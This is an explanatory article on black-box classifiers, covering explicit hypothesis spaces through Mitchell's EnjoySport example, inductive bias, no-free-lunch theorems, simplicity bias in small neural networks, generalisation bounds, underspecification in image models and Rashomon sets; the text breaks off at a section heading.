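# Black-box classifiers: knowing what a learned model does when its hypothesis space is not explicit

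## Classifiers, hypotheses and what it means for a hypothesis space to be explicit

A classifier is a function that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes. A spam filter, for example, labels each email "spam" or "not spam". Programmers can write a classifier by hand as a list of conditions, but for hard problems they usually have a learning program produce the function from labelled examples. The learned function may be right about nearly every new case. Engineers still call it a black box if they can observe its inputs and outputs but nobody, including its makers, can state the rule that connects them.

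An example pairs the features of a case with its label, the class it belongs to. In *Components of Machine Learning*, Jung (2019) distinguishes features, which are easy to measure or compute, from labels, which typically take human work. A learner's training set is the examples it learns from. Developers keep other labelled examples back as a held-out test set, and use the share of these that the finished classifier gets right to estimate its generalisation, meaning its accuracy on new cases from the same source as the training data.

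A hypothesis is a function from inputs to classes, and a learner's hypothesis space is the set of all hypotheses it can express. Designers fix this space when they choose the form of the learner's rules. The space is explicit if they have described it in terms a person can use, so that anyone can read any hypothesis in it as a rule.

### Aldo's water sport

*Concept Learning and the General-to-Specific Ordering* (Mitchell, 1997) gives a textbook example of an explicit hypothesis space small enough to work through by hand. The task, EnjoySport, is to predict the days when a man named Aldo enjoys his favourite water sport. Six attributes describe each day, and the learner has four labelled days.

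| Attribute | Day 1 | Day 2 | Day 3 | Day 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sky | Sunny | Sunny | Rainy | Sunny |
| Air | Warm | Warm | Cold | Warm |
| Humidity | Normal | High | High | High |
| Wind | Strong | Strong | Strong | Strong |
| Water | Warm | Warm | Warm | Cool |
| Forecast | Same | Same | Change | Change |
| Enjoys it? | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

The sky has a third possible value, cloudy, and every other attribute has two, so there are 3 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 96 possible days. A rule in this space is a conjunction of six conditions, one for each attribute. Each condition requires one particular value, accepts any value, or accepts none, and the rule labels a day "yes" only if the day meets all six. That gives 5 × 4 × 4 × 4 × 4 × 4 = 5,120 ways of writing a rule. Of these, 4,148 accept no value for at least one attribute, so they all label every day "no". Counting them as one rule leaves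 973 distinct rules.

We can now eliminate every rule that gets one of the four days wrong. After day 1, a surviving rule must, for each attribute, either require that day's value or allow any value, which leaves 2⁶ = 64 rules. Day 2 differs only in humidity and Aldo enjoyed it too, so no surviving rule can restrict humidity, and 32 remain. Day 3 was a bad day with the same wind and water as day 1, so it eliminates the four rules that restrict nothing beyond wind and water. Day 4 was good despite cool water and a changing forecast, which eliminates every rule that restricts water or forecast.

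Six rules are left: Aldo enjoys (1) sunny days, (2) days with warm air, (3) sunny days with warm air, (4) sunny days with strong wind, (5) days with warm air and strong wind, or (6) sunny days with warm air and strong wind. Mitchell calls the set of hypotheses that fit the training data the version space. His candidate-elimination algorithm finds it without listing every member. It stores the two broadest rules that fit ("sunny" and "warm air") and the narrowest (all three conditions together), since any rule between them also fits.

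The examples so far do not settle which of the six rules is right, but the learner can work out exactly where they disagree. All six give "yes" on a new day with sun, warm air and strong wind, and all six give "no" on a cold, rainy day. On a sunny, warm day with light wind, three give "yes" and three give "no". That is the best day to ask Aldo about, because either answer would eliminate three rules. The six rules agree on 36 of the 92 days the learner has not seen and disagree on the other 56.

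### Where the other predictions come from

There are 2⁹⁶ ways of labelling 96 days, roughly 8 × 10²⁸, and Mitchell's conjunctions cover 973 of them. If the learner could consider every labelling, four examples would carry no information about any other day. 2⁹² labellings would fit those examples. For any unseen day, flipping the label that one of these labellings gives it produces another that fits the examples equally well. The labellings therefore come in pairs that differ only on that day, and exactly half of them label it "yes".

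The 36 firm predictions came from the data together with the restriction to conjunctions. Whatever makes a learner choose one hypothesis over others that fit the data equally well is its inductive bias. Mitchell defines it more strictly as the smallest set of assumptions which, added to the training data, would let one deduce the learner's predictions by logic alone. He ranks three learners by this definition. One that only memorises examples has no bias and labels none of the 92 unseen days. Candidate elimination assumes that the true rule is in its space, and it labels 36. Find-S also assumes that every day is bad unless the data force the opposite, so it takes the narrowest rule and labels all 92, five "yes" and 87 "no". A learner with more bias makes more predictions, but whether they are correct depends on whether the bias is correct.

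The assumption that some conjunction describes the target concept can easily be wrong. If Aldo enjoys days that are "sunny or cloudy", no conjunction describes his preference, and three examples are enough to leave the version space empty. A learner with an ill-suited fixed language may be unable to describe a concept and therefore unable to learn it. Utgoff and Mitchell (1982), in *Acquisition of Appropriate Bias for Inductive Concept Learning*, treated this as the basic difficulty of the field. Their remedy was a program that extends its own language.

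In the 1990s Wolpert and Schaffer generalised the point about unrestricted learners into what people now call the no-free-lunch theorems. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021) illustrate them with oatmeal in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*. Three two-valued features (temperature, colour, smell) make eight possible bowls. Someone has tasted six, which leaves four possible labellings of the last two. Any classifier gets both bowls right under one labelling, one right under two, and neither right under the fourth, so every learner's error on these two bowls, averaged over the four labellings, is one half.

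That averaging gives every possible world the same weight, which Sterkenburg and Grünwald point out amounts to assuming from the start that learning is impossible. In their textbook section *Limitations* (2023), Poole and Mackworth argue that because people and machines do learn, not all functions are equally likely. The modest claim that no method working from data alone succeeds everywhere still holds. It applies even to choosing between methods by their scores on held-out data. Wolpert argues in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020) that scientists' preference for such tests must correspond to some assumption about which functions are likely.

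Sterkenburg and Grünwald do not conclude that all learning methods are equally unjustified, because many standard methods take two inputs, the data and a model (a hypothesis class that a person chooses), and theory can show that such a method does well relative to whatever model it receives. That seems right, but it raises a problem for black boxes, because what the guarantee means in practice depends on how well the person who chose the model understands which hypotheses it contains.

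### Simple in which language?

The usual advice is to choose the simplest rule that fits. Poole and Mackworth use a small example to show that this advice is incomplete until someone chooses a language for stating the rules. Take three true/false features, x, y and z. Define a as true when an odd number of the three are true, b as true when exactly one of x and y is true, and c as true when exactly one of y and z is true. The values of x, y and z can be worked out from a, b and c, so the two vocabularies describe the same eight cases.

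The rule "a" is a single letter in the second vocabulary, but in the first it needs a decision tree that checks all three features on every branch. The reverse also happens, since y is a single letter in the first vocabulary but is true exactly when an odd number of a, b and c are true. Neither set of features is obviously the real one, because each looks contrived to someone who starts from the other. Aldo's case is similar. "Sunny or cloudy" can't be expressed in Mitchell's language, but it becomes a single condition once somebody adds an attribute for whether it is raining.

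Poole and Mackworth are not much worried by this, because human language evolved to be useful and people tend to record data in forms that suit learning. That is a fair answer for attributes like wind and humidity. It is a weaker answer for photographs stored as grids of pixel intensities. Some learning algorithms work well with that form, but hardly anyone could use it to write down a rule for "wolf".

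### Expressible, preferred, chosen

People who say they don't know what a classifier does may not know which functions the learner can express, which of those it prefers when several fit the data, or which one it has learned. All three are known for Aldo's learner. It can express 973 conjunctions, its rule for choosing among them can be stated in one sentence, and anyone can read the conjunction it has learned.

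A neural network consists of simple units, each of which multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers called weights, adds the results, and applies a fixed function to the sum. The network's architecture is the number of units and the pattern of connections between them. A small network for Aldo's problem might take eight input numbers (three for the sky and one for each other attribute), feed them to ten hidden units, and combine the results in one output unit. It would have 101 adjustable numbers, counting one constant per unit.

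A network's architecture determines its hypothesis space exactly. As Jung describes it, the space consists of every function that the given structure of matrix operations and simple non-linear steps can produce. This definition is nearly useless to a person who wants to know which days such a network could pick out. Different settings of the weights can also give the same rule. Swapping two hidden units along with their weights leaves every output unchanged, because the order of terms in a sum makes no difference, and ten hidden units have 3,628,800 possible orderings. A tiny change to one weight will normally change no label either. Conjunctions had duplicates too, but a person could count them and set them aside.

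If we widen the network to one hidden unit for each "yes" day, it can reproduce any of the 2⁹⁶ labellings. By the pairing argument above, the four examples and the hypothesis space then don't determine any of the other labels, so the network's predictions for those days come entirely from its preferences, which are hard to write down. In lecture notes, Riddle (1999) attributes the bias to the interaction between the training procedure and the way weight settings are spread over functions, and summarises it as roughly smooth interpolation between data points. This is far from Mitchell's strict definition and fits better with a looser one from 1980, quoted in a later survey by Gordon and desJardins, which counts any basis for choosing between generalisations other than agreement with the examples. For very small networks, researchers can describe the preferences more precisely by measuring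 how often randomly drawn weights produce each function.

An experiment by Abela in *Representation Does Matter* shows that a network can be able to express a function without preferring it when it learns from examples. The task was parity, which means deciding whether a string of zeros and ones contains an even number of ones. Given all 256 strings of length eight, a network with 64 hidden units fitted them within seconds, so it could express parity. Yet when Abela held some strings back, his networks never labelled the missing ones correctly, even after training on as many as 85 per cent of the strings. A learner that tried short grammars before longer ones found parity from fewer than twenty suitable strings. Abela's networks were small and ran on commercial software of the period, and the paper gives few details of the runs, so the result should not be read as a limit on networks in general.

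A trained network's function is stored in full as a file of numbers. Anyone with the file can compute the output for any input, but the file doesn't state the rule in a form people can understand. The same problem can arise with much simpler formulas. Jung gives the example of a predictor that multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results. Applied to a photograph, it has one weight for each colour value of each pixel, and someone who reads those millions of weights may still be unable to say what the predictor responds to. Explicitness therefore comes in degrees, and depends on what the features mean and how many of them a rule involves, as well as on the form of the rule.

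### Secret rules and unreadable ones

A model can be a black box because its owner keeps it secret or because its function is too complex to interpret. A lender might score applicants with a short list of conditions and refuse to publish it. The lender can read the rule, and so could anyone else if it were disclosed. A hospital might use a network whose weights are all public, but publishing them doesn't help because the function is too complex to understand. Commercial systems are often both secret and complex, and people who treat these as one problem can demand transparency and receive a file that nobody can interpret.

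A secret rule is easier to work out when the hypothesis space is explicit. Suppose Aldo keeps his rule to himself but will answer questions about particular days, and an outsider knows that the rule is a conjunction and knows one day Aldo enjoys. The outsider can find the rule with six questions, each changing one attribute of that day. The rule mentions exactly the attributes whose change turns the answer to "no". For a neural network, whose rule has no known form, the same six questions show only which attributes matter near that day. Wind might matter only when the water is cold, for example, and changing one attribute at a time on a day with warm water might not reveal this.

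People most often offer a test score as evidence in place of a rule, but Aldo's six surviving rules show how little a score can establish. If every test day comes from the 36 on which the rules agree, all six get the same score, yet they conflict on 56 other days. A larger and more varied test would separate them if someone knew which days to include. With six readable rules, anyone can see that those are the days on which the rules conflict. With a network there is no list of rules to compare, and two networks with the same score may differ in ways their makers have not thought to test. What does a good test score leave unknown about a classifier, and how can people find out the rest?

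## A small network whose possible functions can be counted

It is not obvious why neural networks often get good test scores. An image classifier, like a very wide network for Aldo's problem, could label unseen cases in any way, yet it labels new images well. Its success must come from a bias toward some of the functions that fit the training data. A group at Oxford measured such a bias directly, in a network so small that they knew exactly how many functions it could compute.

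### Networks that fit random labels

*Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) sets out the classical explanation of generalisation, which starts from the size of the hypothesis space. The generalisation gap is the difference between a classifier's error on its training examples and its error on new cases from the same source. It depends on the capacity of the hypothesis space, roughly how flexibly the space can fit arbitrary labels. If the capacity is finite and there are enough examples, the gap is probably small for every hypothesis in the space at once, so it doesn't matter which one the learner picks. Intuitively, a learner that can fit only a few of the possible labellings is unlikely to have fitted the real one by luck.

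Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, tested whether this could account for the success of image networks. They took CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and replaced each training image's label with a class chosen at random. The labels then had no connection to the pictures, so they expected training to stall or at least slow down a great deal. A small version of Inception, an image-recognition architecture, with about 1.65 million weights, fitted the random labels perfectly with no change to the training settings. Its accuracy on the test images was 9.78 per cent, about what guessing would give. The same network also fitted its training set perfectly when trained on the true labels, and it then labelled 85.75 per cent of the test images correctly.

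Networks also fitted the training labels when Zhang and colleagues replaced the pictures with random noise. On ImageNet, which has about a million images in 1,000 classes, a larger Inception network fitted 95.20 per cent of the random labels, although the researchers had not adjusted its settings for the task.

The two CIFAR-10 runs had the same architecture, number of weights and training algorithm. Capacity depends only on the architecture, so it cannot explain why one run generalised and the other did not. Rademacher complexity, a standard measure of capacity, is the average degree to which the best hypothesis in the space can match random labels, which is nearly what the experiment tested. When networks can match random labels perfectly, the measure is close to its maximum of 1, and the resulting limit on error is too loose to be useful.

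Zhang and colleagues also tested whether the standard precautions against overfitting explain the good test scores. Inception got 89.05 per cent of test images right when trained with randomly cropped images and weight decay, a penalty on large weights. It still got 85.75 per cent right without either, so the precautions help but most of the accuracy does not depend on them. Architecture made a larger difference. A fully connected network, in which every unit feeds every unit in the next layer, had a similar number of weights (about 1.74 million) and also fitted the true training labels perfectly, but it got only 52.39 per cent of test images right, 33 points below Inception without the precautions. Both networks can fit random labels, so this difference comes from which of the many functions that fit the training data each one tends to reach.

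Agudelo, Guigue and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Space Search Trajectory Networks*, repeated the random-label test with small fully connected networks and followed their predictions during training from 20 random starting points. The runs soon passed through similar sets of predictions when the labels were real, but stayed apart when the labels were shuffled. How sharp this contrast looks depends partly on how similar the researchers require two sets of predictions to be before counting them as the same.

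### Seven bits in, one bit out

Nobody can list the functions an image network can express, let alone measure how likely each one is. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (Mingard, Rees and colleagues, 2025) therefore studies a much smaller problem. Each input is a string of seven zeros and ones, so there are 2⁷ = 128 possible inputs, and a classifier answers 0 or 1 for each. Its answers, written in a fixed order, make a string of 128 bits. Two networks with the same string are the same classifier, even if their weights differ. There are 2¹²⁸ such strings, about 3.4 × 10³⁸.

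Their network has ten layers, a hidden width of 40 units and well over ten thousand weights, and it can express all of these functions. The researchers trained it on 64 of the 128 inputs until it got all 64 right. About 1.8 × 10¹⁹ functions (2⁶⁴) match those 64 answers, one for each way of filling in the other 64. A learner that picks among them with equal probability does no better than chance on the unseen inputs, like Aldo's unrestricted learner.

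To find out which functions the network tends to compute, the researchers first studied it without training. They drew every weight at random from a normal distribution, ran all 128 inputs through the network and recorded the string of outputs, repeating this 100 million times. The share of draws that give a particular function is an estimate of its prior, the probability that a network with randomly drawn weights computes that function. If all 2¹²⁸ functions were equally likely, the chance of seeing any function twice in 100 million draws would be less than one in 10²². But some functions came up repeatedly. The researchers compare their ranking with Zipf's law, under which the tenth most common function is a tenth as common as the first, and the first would turn up about once in 89 draws.

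The common functions are simple ones. The researchers measured the complexity of each 128-bit string with a Lempel-Ziv measure, which is related to the methods that compress computer files. It scans the string and counts the new patterns, so a string of 128 zeros scores very low and a record of 128 coin tosses scores high. They used it in place of Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that prints the string, because no algorithm can compute that length in general. Simplicity depends on the language used to describe a function, as the earlier example of the two vocabularies showed. Here a function is simple if its table of answers compresses well, and the researchers report similar results with other measures.

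The relation they found is roughly exponential. If K is the complexity of a function f, then

P(f) ≲ 2^(−aK + b),

where a and b are constants. Each extra unit of complexity lowers the ceiling on a function's probability by the same factor. It is only a ceiling, so a complex function cannot be common but a simple one may still be rare.

Valle-Pérez, Camargo and Louis had already described the pattern in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (2018). They expected it wherever a suitable nonlinear map has many more inputs than outputs, as when a huge number of weight settings produce a smaller number of functions. They left open when a compression measure is a good substitute for Kolmogorov complexity. De Palma, Kiani and Lloyd noted in *Random deep neural networks are biased towards simple functions* (2018) that the existing evidence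 was numerical and lacked a rigorous proof.

### Weakening the preference

Even if networks both favour simple functions and generalise well, the bias towards simple functions may not be why they generalise. Earlier studies could not settle this because they could not change the bias much while leaving the rest of the network alone. Mingard and colleagues did so with networks whose units apply tanh, a smooth S-shaped curve. In deep networks of this type, the bias depends on the standard deviation of the distribution from which the weights are drawn. The bias is strong at a standard deviation of 1 and weaker at 8, while the architecture and the set of functions it can express stay the same.

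They trained each version on the same kind of task from 1,000 random starting points. When the target function was simple, the version with spread 8 made significantly more errors on the unseen inputs. The difference shrank as the target became more complex, and both versions did badly on very complex targets.

The researchers estimate that in the version with spread 8, the simplest functions are still about 10²⁵ times as probable as the average function. This version generalises badly because the number of functions with complexity K grows roughly as 2^K. A learner can therefore give each simple function a higher probability than each complex one and still nearly always arrive at a complex one.

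If a function of complexity K has probability proportional to 2^(−K), every level of complexity has about the same total probability, because there are about 2^K functions at level K. If the bias is slightly weaker, with probability proportional to 2^(−0.8K), a particular function of complexity 20 is still 2⁸⁰ (about 10²⁴) times as probable as one of complexity 120. But level 120 has 2¹⁰⁰ times as many functions, so its total probability is 2²⁰ (about a million) times that of level 20.

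The measured total was nearly flat across the levels of complexity with spread 1, but heavily tilted towards complex functions with spread 8. *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?* (preprint, 2023) described the bias as strong enough to counteract the growth in the number of functions. In the published abstract, the bias "exactly counteracts" the growth, a strong phrase for a nearly flat curve measured in one small system.

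In another experiment, the researchers trained on 100 inputs and discarded every solution whose complexity exceeded a chosen limit. If the limit was below the target's complexity, training typically could not reach zero errors. Error on unseen inputs was lowest when the limit equalled the target's complexity. Raising the limit further steadily increased the unbiased learner's error but hardly affected the network with spread 1, which almost never found the more complex functions that the higher limit allowed. In 10,000 samples, that network's solutions all had complexities of about 70 or less, while those of the network with spread 8 were all about 70 or more.

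### A thousand starting points

Training from 1,000 starting points produces different functions. For each of three targets, the researchers plotted the complexity and error of every function they obtained, and the points are scattered. All the functions are perfect on the 64 training inputs but differ on the rest. With spread 1, the most common function was typically simpler than the target, while with spread 8 the functions were typically more complex. The strongly biased network can therefore miss a real complication in the target when a simpler function also fits the examples.

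Comparing the strings of 128 answers from two of these functions shows exactly how they differ. This is possible only because there are so few inputs. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers, and even if each number could take only two values, there would be 2³⁰⁷² images to check.

### From random weights to trained networks

The prior describes untrained networks. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities on evidence, relates it to networks that fit their data. Any function that gets even one training example wrong gets zero probability, and the remaining functions keep their relative probabilities. In principle, one could obtain a trained network by drawing random weights until a draw fit the data.

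Real training uses stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which adjusts the weights in small steps to reduce the error. It need not favour the same functions as repeated random draws. Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues compared the two across many data sets and architectures in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (2020) and found that they agree to a first approximation.

The Oxford group used this to predict the results of training, multiplying the total prior at each level of complexity by the chance that the best functions at that level would fit the training set. That chance falls quickly as error rises. If we treat the examples as independent draws, a function that is wrong on 5 per cent of inputs fits all 64 examples with probability 0.95⁶⁴, about 0.04, and one that is wrong on half of them fits with probability 2⁻⁶⁴. Larger training sets therefore leave functions whose complexity is close to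 the target's. The predicted distributions matched the main features of what training produced for three targets, several training set sizes and both spreads.

If this is right, much of the bias exists before training starts, in the architecture and in how engineers draw the starting weights. The researchers still expect training to matter for the features a network learns to extract from its inputs, and they think those features help explain why deep networks outperform other methods on large data sets.

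### How far the small system carries

The *Peer Review File* published with the article records a sharp disagreement. One referee objected that nobody uses a ten-layer network on seven binary inputs, and proposed a title limited to that case. The researchers replied that physicists learn about magnets from the Ising model, which is also drastically simplified. They added that a network able to express all 2¹²⁸ functions can easily overfit, which is the problem they wanted to explain, and that calculations for infinitely wide networks gave very similar results. That referee was not persuaded, but two others supported publication.

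The evidence from images is weaker. The researchers trained fully connected networks on 1,000 pictures of handwritten digits and on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images, and error rose with the spread of the weights, as it had in the small system. When they corrupted a quarter or half of the digit labels, which makes the target more complex, the advantage of the strongly biased networks narrowed. But they could not calculate how likely functions of different complexity were to fit the images, and they had to measure complexity differently, by how densely the boundaries between classes are packed. The similar results make it plausible that the same explanation applies to images, but they do not establish it.

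They also separate the question of why large networks generalise at all from the question of why some do better than others. The simplicity bias is their answer to the first, but it does not explain why Inception beats a fully connected network by 33 points on the same photographs.

A bias towards simple functions helps only if the true labels follow a simple pattern. *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* warns that the same bias probably does harm on more random data. The strongly biased, weakly biased and unbiased learners do equally badly when averaged over all possible targets, as the no-free-lunch theorems require. Lin and colleagues proposed in 2017 that the data people care about may be simple in the relevant sense because the laws of physics tend to produce mathematically simple functions.

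### A guarantee for each function

Capacity says nothing useful about these networks because it treats the hypothesis space as a whole. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, draws attention to an older kind of result that gives each hypothesis its own guarantee, the countable-hypothesis bound. Before seeing the data, someone divides a total probability of 1 among the hypotheses, so that each hypothesis h gets a share P(h). Then, with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of n independent training examples, every hypothesis satisfies

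error ≤ training error + √((ln 1/P(h) + ln 1/δ) / 2n).

By a standard result called Hoeffding's inequality, the probability that the true error of a hypothesis fixed in advance exceeds its training error by more than ε is at most e^(−2nε²). Setting this bound equal to an allowed failure probability of δP(h) and solving for ε gives the square root above. The probability that any of the guarantees fails is at most the sum of the allowed failure probabilities, which is at most δ. Hypotheses with a larger P(h) get tighter guarantees.

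Suppose a network has perfectly fitted 64 examples drawn independently from the 128 inputs, and let δ = 0.05. (The Oxford training sets contained 64 different inputs, so this illustrates the bound and is not a result about their runs.) With a uniform prior, every function has probability 2⁻¹²⁸, so ln 1/P(h) is 88.7. Since ln 1/δ is 3.0, the bound is √(91.7/128), or about 0.85. This guarantee is worthless, because tossing a coin gives an error of about 0.5. If the learned function had a prior of 2⁻²⁰, the bound would be √(16.9/128), or about 0.36.

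A classifier with no training errors has a tighter bound, which Mingard and colleagues use in a simpler form. A function with true error ε fits n independent examples with probability at most e^(−nε). Dividing the failure probability among the functions as before gives error ≤ (ln 1/P(h) + ln 1/δ) / n.

| Prior of the learned function | General bound | Bound for zero training error |
|---|---|---|
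| 1 (someone named it before seeing the data) | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| 2⁻²⁰ | 0.36 | 0.26 |
| 2⁻⁴⁰ | 0.49 | 0.48 |
| 2⁻¹²⁸ (all functions equally likely) | 0.85 | 1.43 |

So a network that can express every function may still come with a guarantee, provided it learns one to which the prior gave enough probability. But the guarantee gives very little information about that function. An error of 0.36 over 128 inputs allows 46 wrong answers. A learner that memorised 64 of the inputs and guessed at random on the rest would make about 32 mistakes, well within that limit.

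A much stronger guarantee would leave the same gap. Suppose we knew that a network had made at most six mistakes on the 64 unseen inputs. For any given target, more than 83 million functions fit the training set and meet this condition. Two of them can disagree on as many as 12 inputs, and the bound doesn't identify which ones. The original guarantee limits only the average error over cases from the same source as the training examples. We can apply it using a function's prior and training error, without knowing anything else about what the function does.

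### Guarantees from compression

Nobody can draw random weights to estimate the prior of the function a large image network has learned, because no feasible number of draws would produce that function. Wilson describes an alternative that bases the prior on description length. If a fixed code can express a hypothesis in C bits, the hypothesis can have a prior of about 2^(−C), with a small correction. A developer can train a network by any method, measure its training error, compress the file that stores it, and use the compressed size in bits as C.

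The formula's upper limit on the error depends heavily on how much the network is compressed. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images. If we store Inception's 1.65 million weights at 32 bits each, the limit is about 1,900 per cent. To guarantee an error of at most 16.6 per cent for a network with no training errors, the formula requires a description of about 500 bytes. Wilson reports that in 2022 Lotfi and colleagues obtained a limit of 16.6 per cent, which holds with at least 95 per cent probability, for a model with millions of weights on this data set.

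Related results called PAC-Bayes bounds (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct") apply when the learner picks at random among many functions. If many functions would do equally well, the learner doesn't need to specify a particular one. The bound therefore replaces the number of bits needed to specify one function with the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far the learner's distribution over functions departs from the prior. For example, if 1,024 functions would do equally well, each with a prior of 2⁻²⁰, and the learner picks one uniformly at random, the divergence is 10 bits, compared with 20 bits for specifying one function.

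A description that is short in this sense may still be unreadable to a person. Its length is measured in a fixed programming language, and the code doesn't have to specify the network's architecture. Five hundred bytes of compressed weights are shorter than a paragraph of English but no easier to interpret than the original file.

### Whether deep learning is a special case

Wilson argues more broadly that the random-label experiment does not require a new theory of generalisation and that its results are not peculiar to neural networks. He bases this on what he calls soft inductive bias. A hard bias removes hypotheses from the space, as Mitchell's restriction to conjunctions does, while a soft bias keeps them all but favours some over others, even when they fit the data equally well.

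Wilson's example is a polynomial. A curve of order 2 cannot follow a complicated pattern, and an unrestricted curve of order 15 is liable to follow the noise in a small sample. Wilson keeps all 15 orders but adds a penalty that grows with the order of the term, so the curve uses the higher terms only when they are needed to fit the data. In his tests on three problems with varying amounts of data, this version always matched or beat the other two. A 150th-order polynomial with the same kind of penalty fits structured data reasonably well and can also fit pure noise perfectly, a combination that Zhang and colleagues found surprising in image networks. Wilson also shows the effect in a Gaussian process, an older statistical method. It fits CIFAR-10 perfectly even when some of the labels are wrong, and its accuracy on new images declines steadily as the share of wrong labels rises.

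He does consider deep networks distinctive in other ways, including their ability to learn their own representations of the data and the range of problems on which one kind of model succeeds. The argument that overfitting in deep networks is not especially mysterious is strong, since a polynomial does the same thing.

The weak point is the word "simple". Sterkenburg and colleagues accept that theorems connect small classes of hypotheses with good generalisation, but they deny that any theorem connects the simplicity of an individual function with it. They think that calling a network's preferences "simplicity" makes a substantial assumption look like a familiar rule of method. Wilson's bound is not a counterexample, because its proof doesn't use simplicity. If we chose 2²⁰ of the 2¹²⁸ functions at random, gave each a prior of 2⁻²⁰, and found that one fitted the 64 examples, its guarantee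 would be the same 0.36. But the chance that any of them would fit 64 different inputs is only about 2⁻⁴⁴. A prior that favours short descriptions works better than a random choice because real labels tend to have short descriptions. This is an empirical fact that no theorem about learning can establish, and Wilson cites work by Goldblum and colleagues as evidence for it.

Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, agree with Wilson that a bias towards simple functions captures something important, but they write that researchers have characterised it precisely only "in highly specific settings". They do not know whether networks minimise Kolmogorov complexity, circuit size, the size of the weights or something else, or when networks do so exactly and when only approximately. They expect the answer to come from close study of how training,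 architecture and data interact.

These positions conflict less than their titles suggest. Wilson explains how a very flexible learner can generalise if it has a suitable bias, while Simon and colleagues want to know which bias a given network has and what produces it. The Oxford experiments give a fairly detailed answer for networks with seven binary inputs, but nothing comparable exists for networks that classify photographs. Even a complete answer would describe only the kinds of function that training tends to produce, so the owner of a particular network would still have to examine it to find out which function it had learned.

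## Image classifiers with equal test scores and different behaviour

Nobody can compare photograph classifiers on every possible input, as the Oxford group could with its small networks, but engineers can train the same classifier many times and see where the resulting models differ. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues did this for several kinds of model in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2022, first released in 2020). A pipeline is the full procedure by which developers train and validate a model, and they call it underspecified when it can return many distinct models with equally strong test scores. They found that such models can behave very differently on the data they receive in use.

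### Fifty copies of one network

In one experiment, researchers trained ResNet-50, a standard 50-layer image network, on ImageNet 50 times. They changed only the random seed, which determines random choices such as the starting weights. The 50 networks averaged 75.9 per cent correct on ordinary held-out images, with a standard deviation of 0.11 percentage points, so they were equivalent by the usual standard of test accuracy.

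The researchers then gave the networks stress tests, which use images that deliberately differ from the training data. One set uses ordinary test images damaged by blur, pixelation and other corruptions. On heavily pixelated images the networks got just under 20 per cent right on average, with a standard deviation of about 2.4 points, more than 20 times the spread on clean images. A network's score on clean images correlated only weakly with its scores on corrupted ones, and doing well on one kind of corruption did not reliably predict doing well on another.

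Another stress test, ObjectNet, shows familiar objects in unusual positions and settings. The networks' accuracy on it averaged about 26 per cent, with a spread of only about 0.2 points, so they still looked interchangeable by that measure. But on average, two of these networks gave different answers to 50.9 per cent of the ObjectNet images, compared with 16.0 per cent of the ordinary ones.

The study's medical examples are smaller. In one, the researchers trained ten networks to grade photographs of the retina for damage caused by diabetes, again varying only the seed. The ten did about equally well on photographs from the types of camera in the training data, but their performance varied much more on a camera type missing from that data. A clinic that bought the new camera would get a better or worse screening tool depending on an arbitrary seed, and could not have learned which from the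 original test. Ten networks for skin conditions similarly differed in their accuracy on different skin types.

D'Amour and colleagues separate this from a more familiar problem, a structural mismatch between the training data and the cases met in use. If the best rule for the training data relies on a cue that is absent in the clinic, every good training run will produce a network that fails there, for the same reason. In an underspecified pipeline, some runs produce networks that work on the new cases and others don't, and the training data and ordinary test give no basis for choosing between them. So one network's success in a trial is weak evidence that the next network from the same pipeline will succeed, even if the engineers changed only the seed.

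### How far two good classifiers can disagree

Suppose two yes-or-no classifiers are each 90 per cent accurate on the same 100 cases, so each gets ten wrong. With only two possible answers, they disagree on a case exactly when one is right and the other is wrong. If they share k mistakes, they disagree on 20 − 2k cases, from 0 if all ten mistakes are the same to 20 if they share none. If their mistakes were independent, we would expect one shared mistake and 18 disagreements. If no two of ten such classifiers shared a mistake, then on each of the 100 cases one classifier would disagree with the other nine.

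The same arithmetic works for the ImageNet networks, except that with 1,000 classes two networks can also be wrong in different ways. Each network is wrong on about 24.1 per cent of images, and two copies trained with different seeds disagree on 16.0 per cent. Even if one of the pair were right in every disagreement, both would be wrong on (24.1 + 24.1 − 16.0) / 2, or about 16.1 per cent, of all images. So another copy also gets wrong at least two thirds of the images that a typical network gets wrong. If their mistakes were independent, exactly one of the two would be right on about 37 per cent of images, rather than at most 16.0 per cent. Most of the errors therefore come from something the copies have in common, perhaps the architecture, the data or some bad labels.

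The ordinary test cannot rank the copies either. It has 50,000 images, and when two networks disagree on 16 per cent of them, the random choice of test images alone can produce a gap of nearly 0.2 points between their scores. Most of the gaps between the 50 scores are no bigger than that.

### The Rashomon set

The statistician Leo Breiman described this multiplicity of good models in 2001 and called it the Rashomon effect, after Kurosawa's film in which four accounts of one killing conflict. The models concerned make up the Rashomon set. *Can we Agree?* (2023) gives a common definition:

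R(F, f*, ε) = { f in F such that L(f) ≤ L(f*) + ε }

A Rashomon set contains the models in a class F that perform nearly as well as the best one, f*. Some researchers include every model f whose loss L(f), such as its error rate, is at most L(f*) + ε, where ε is a margin they choose. Others set the margin as a proportion, L(f) ≤ (1 + ε) L(f*). If the best model has an error of 10 per cent and ε is 0.05, the first definition admits models with errors of up to 15 per cent, and the second admits only those up to 10.5 per cent. Researchers also differ on whether to measure loss on training data or held-out data. A claim that a problem has a "large Rashomon set" means little unless these choices are known.

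Mitchell's version space is a special case of the Rashomon set. When the loss is training error and the margin is zero, the Rashomon set for Aldo's four days consists of the six conjunctions that fit all four.

The Rashomon set is defined for a class of models and a loss, and it includes every network whose loss is within the margin, even those that no training run would reach. Underspecification concerns only the models that a particular training pipeline returns. Fifty trained copies of ResNet-50 are a sample of what one pipeline produces, so they may be poor evidence about the rest of the Rashomon set.

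### Listing every good tree

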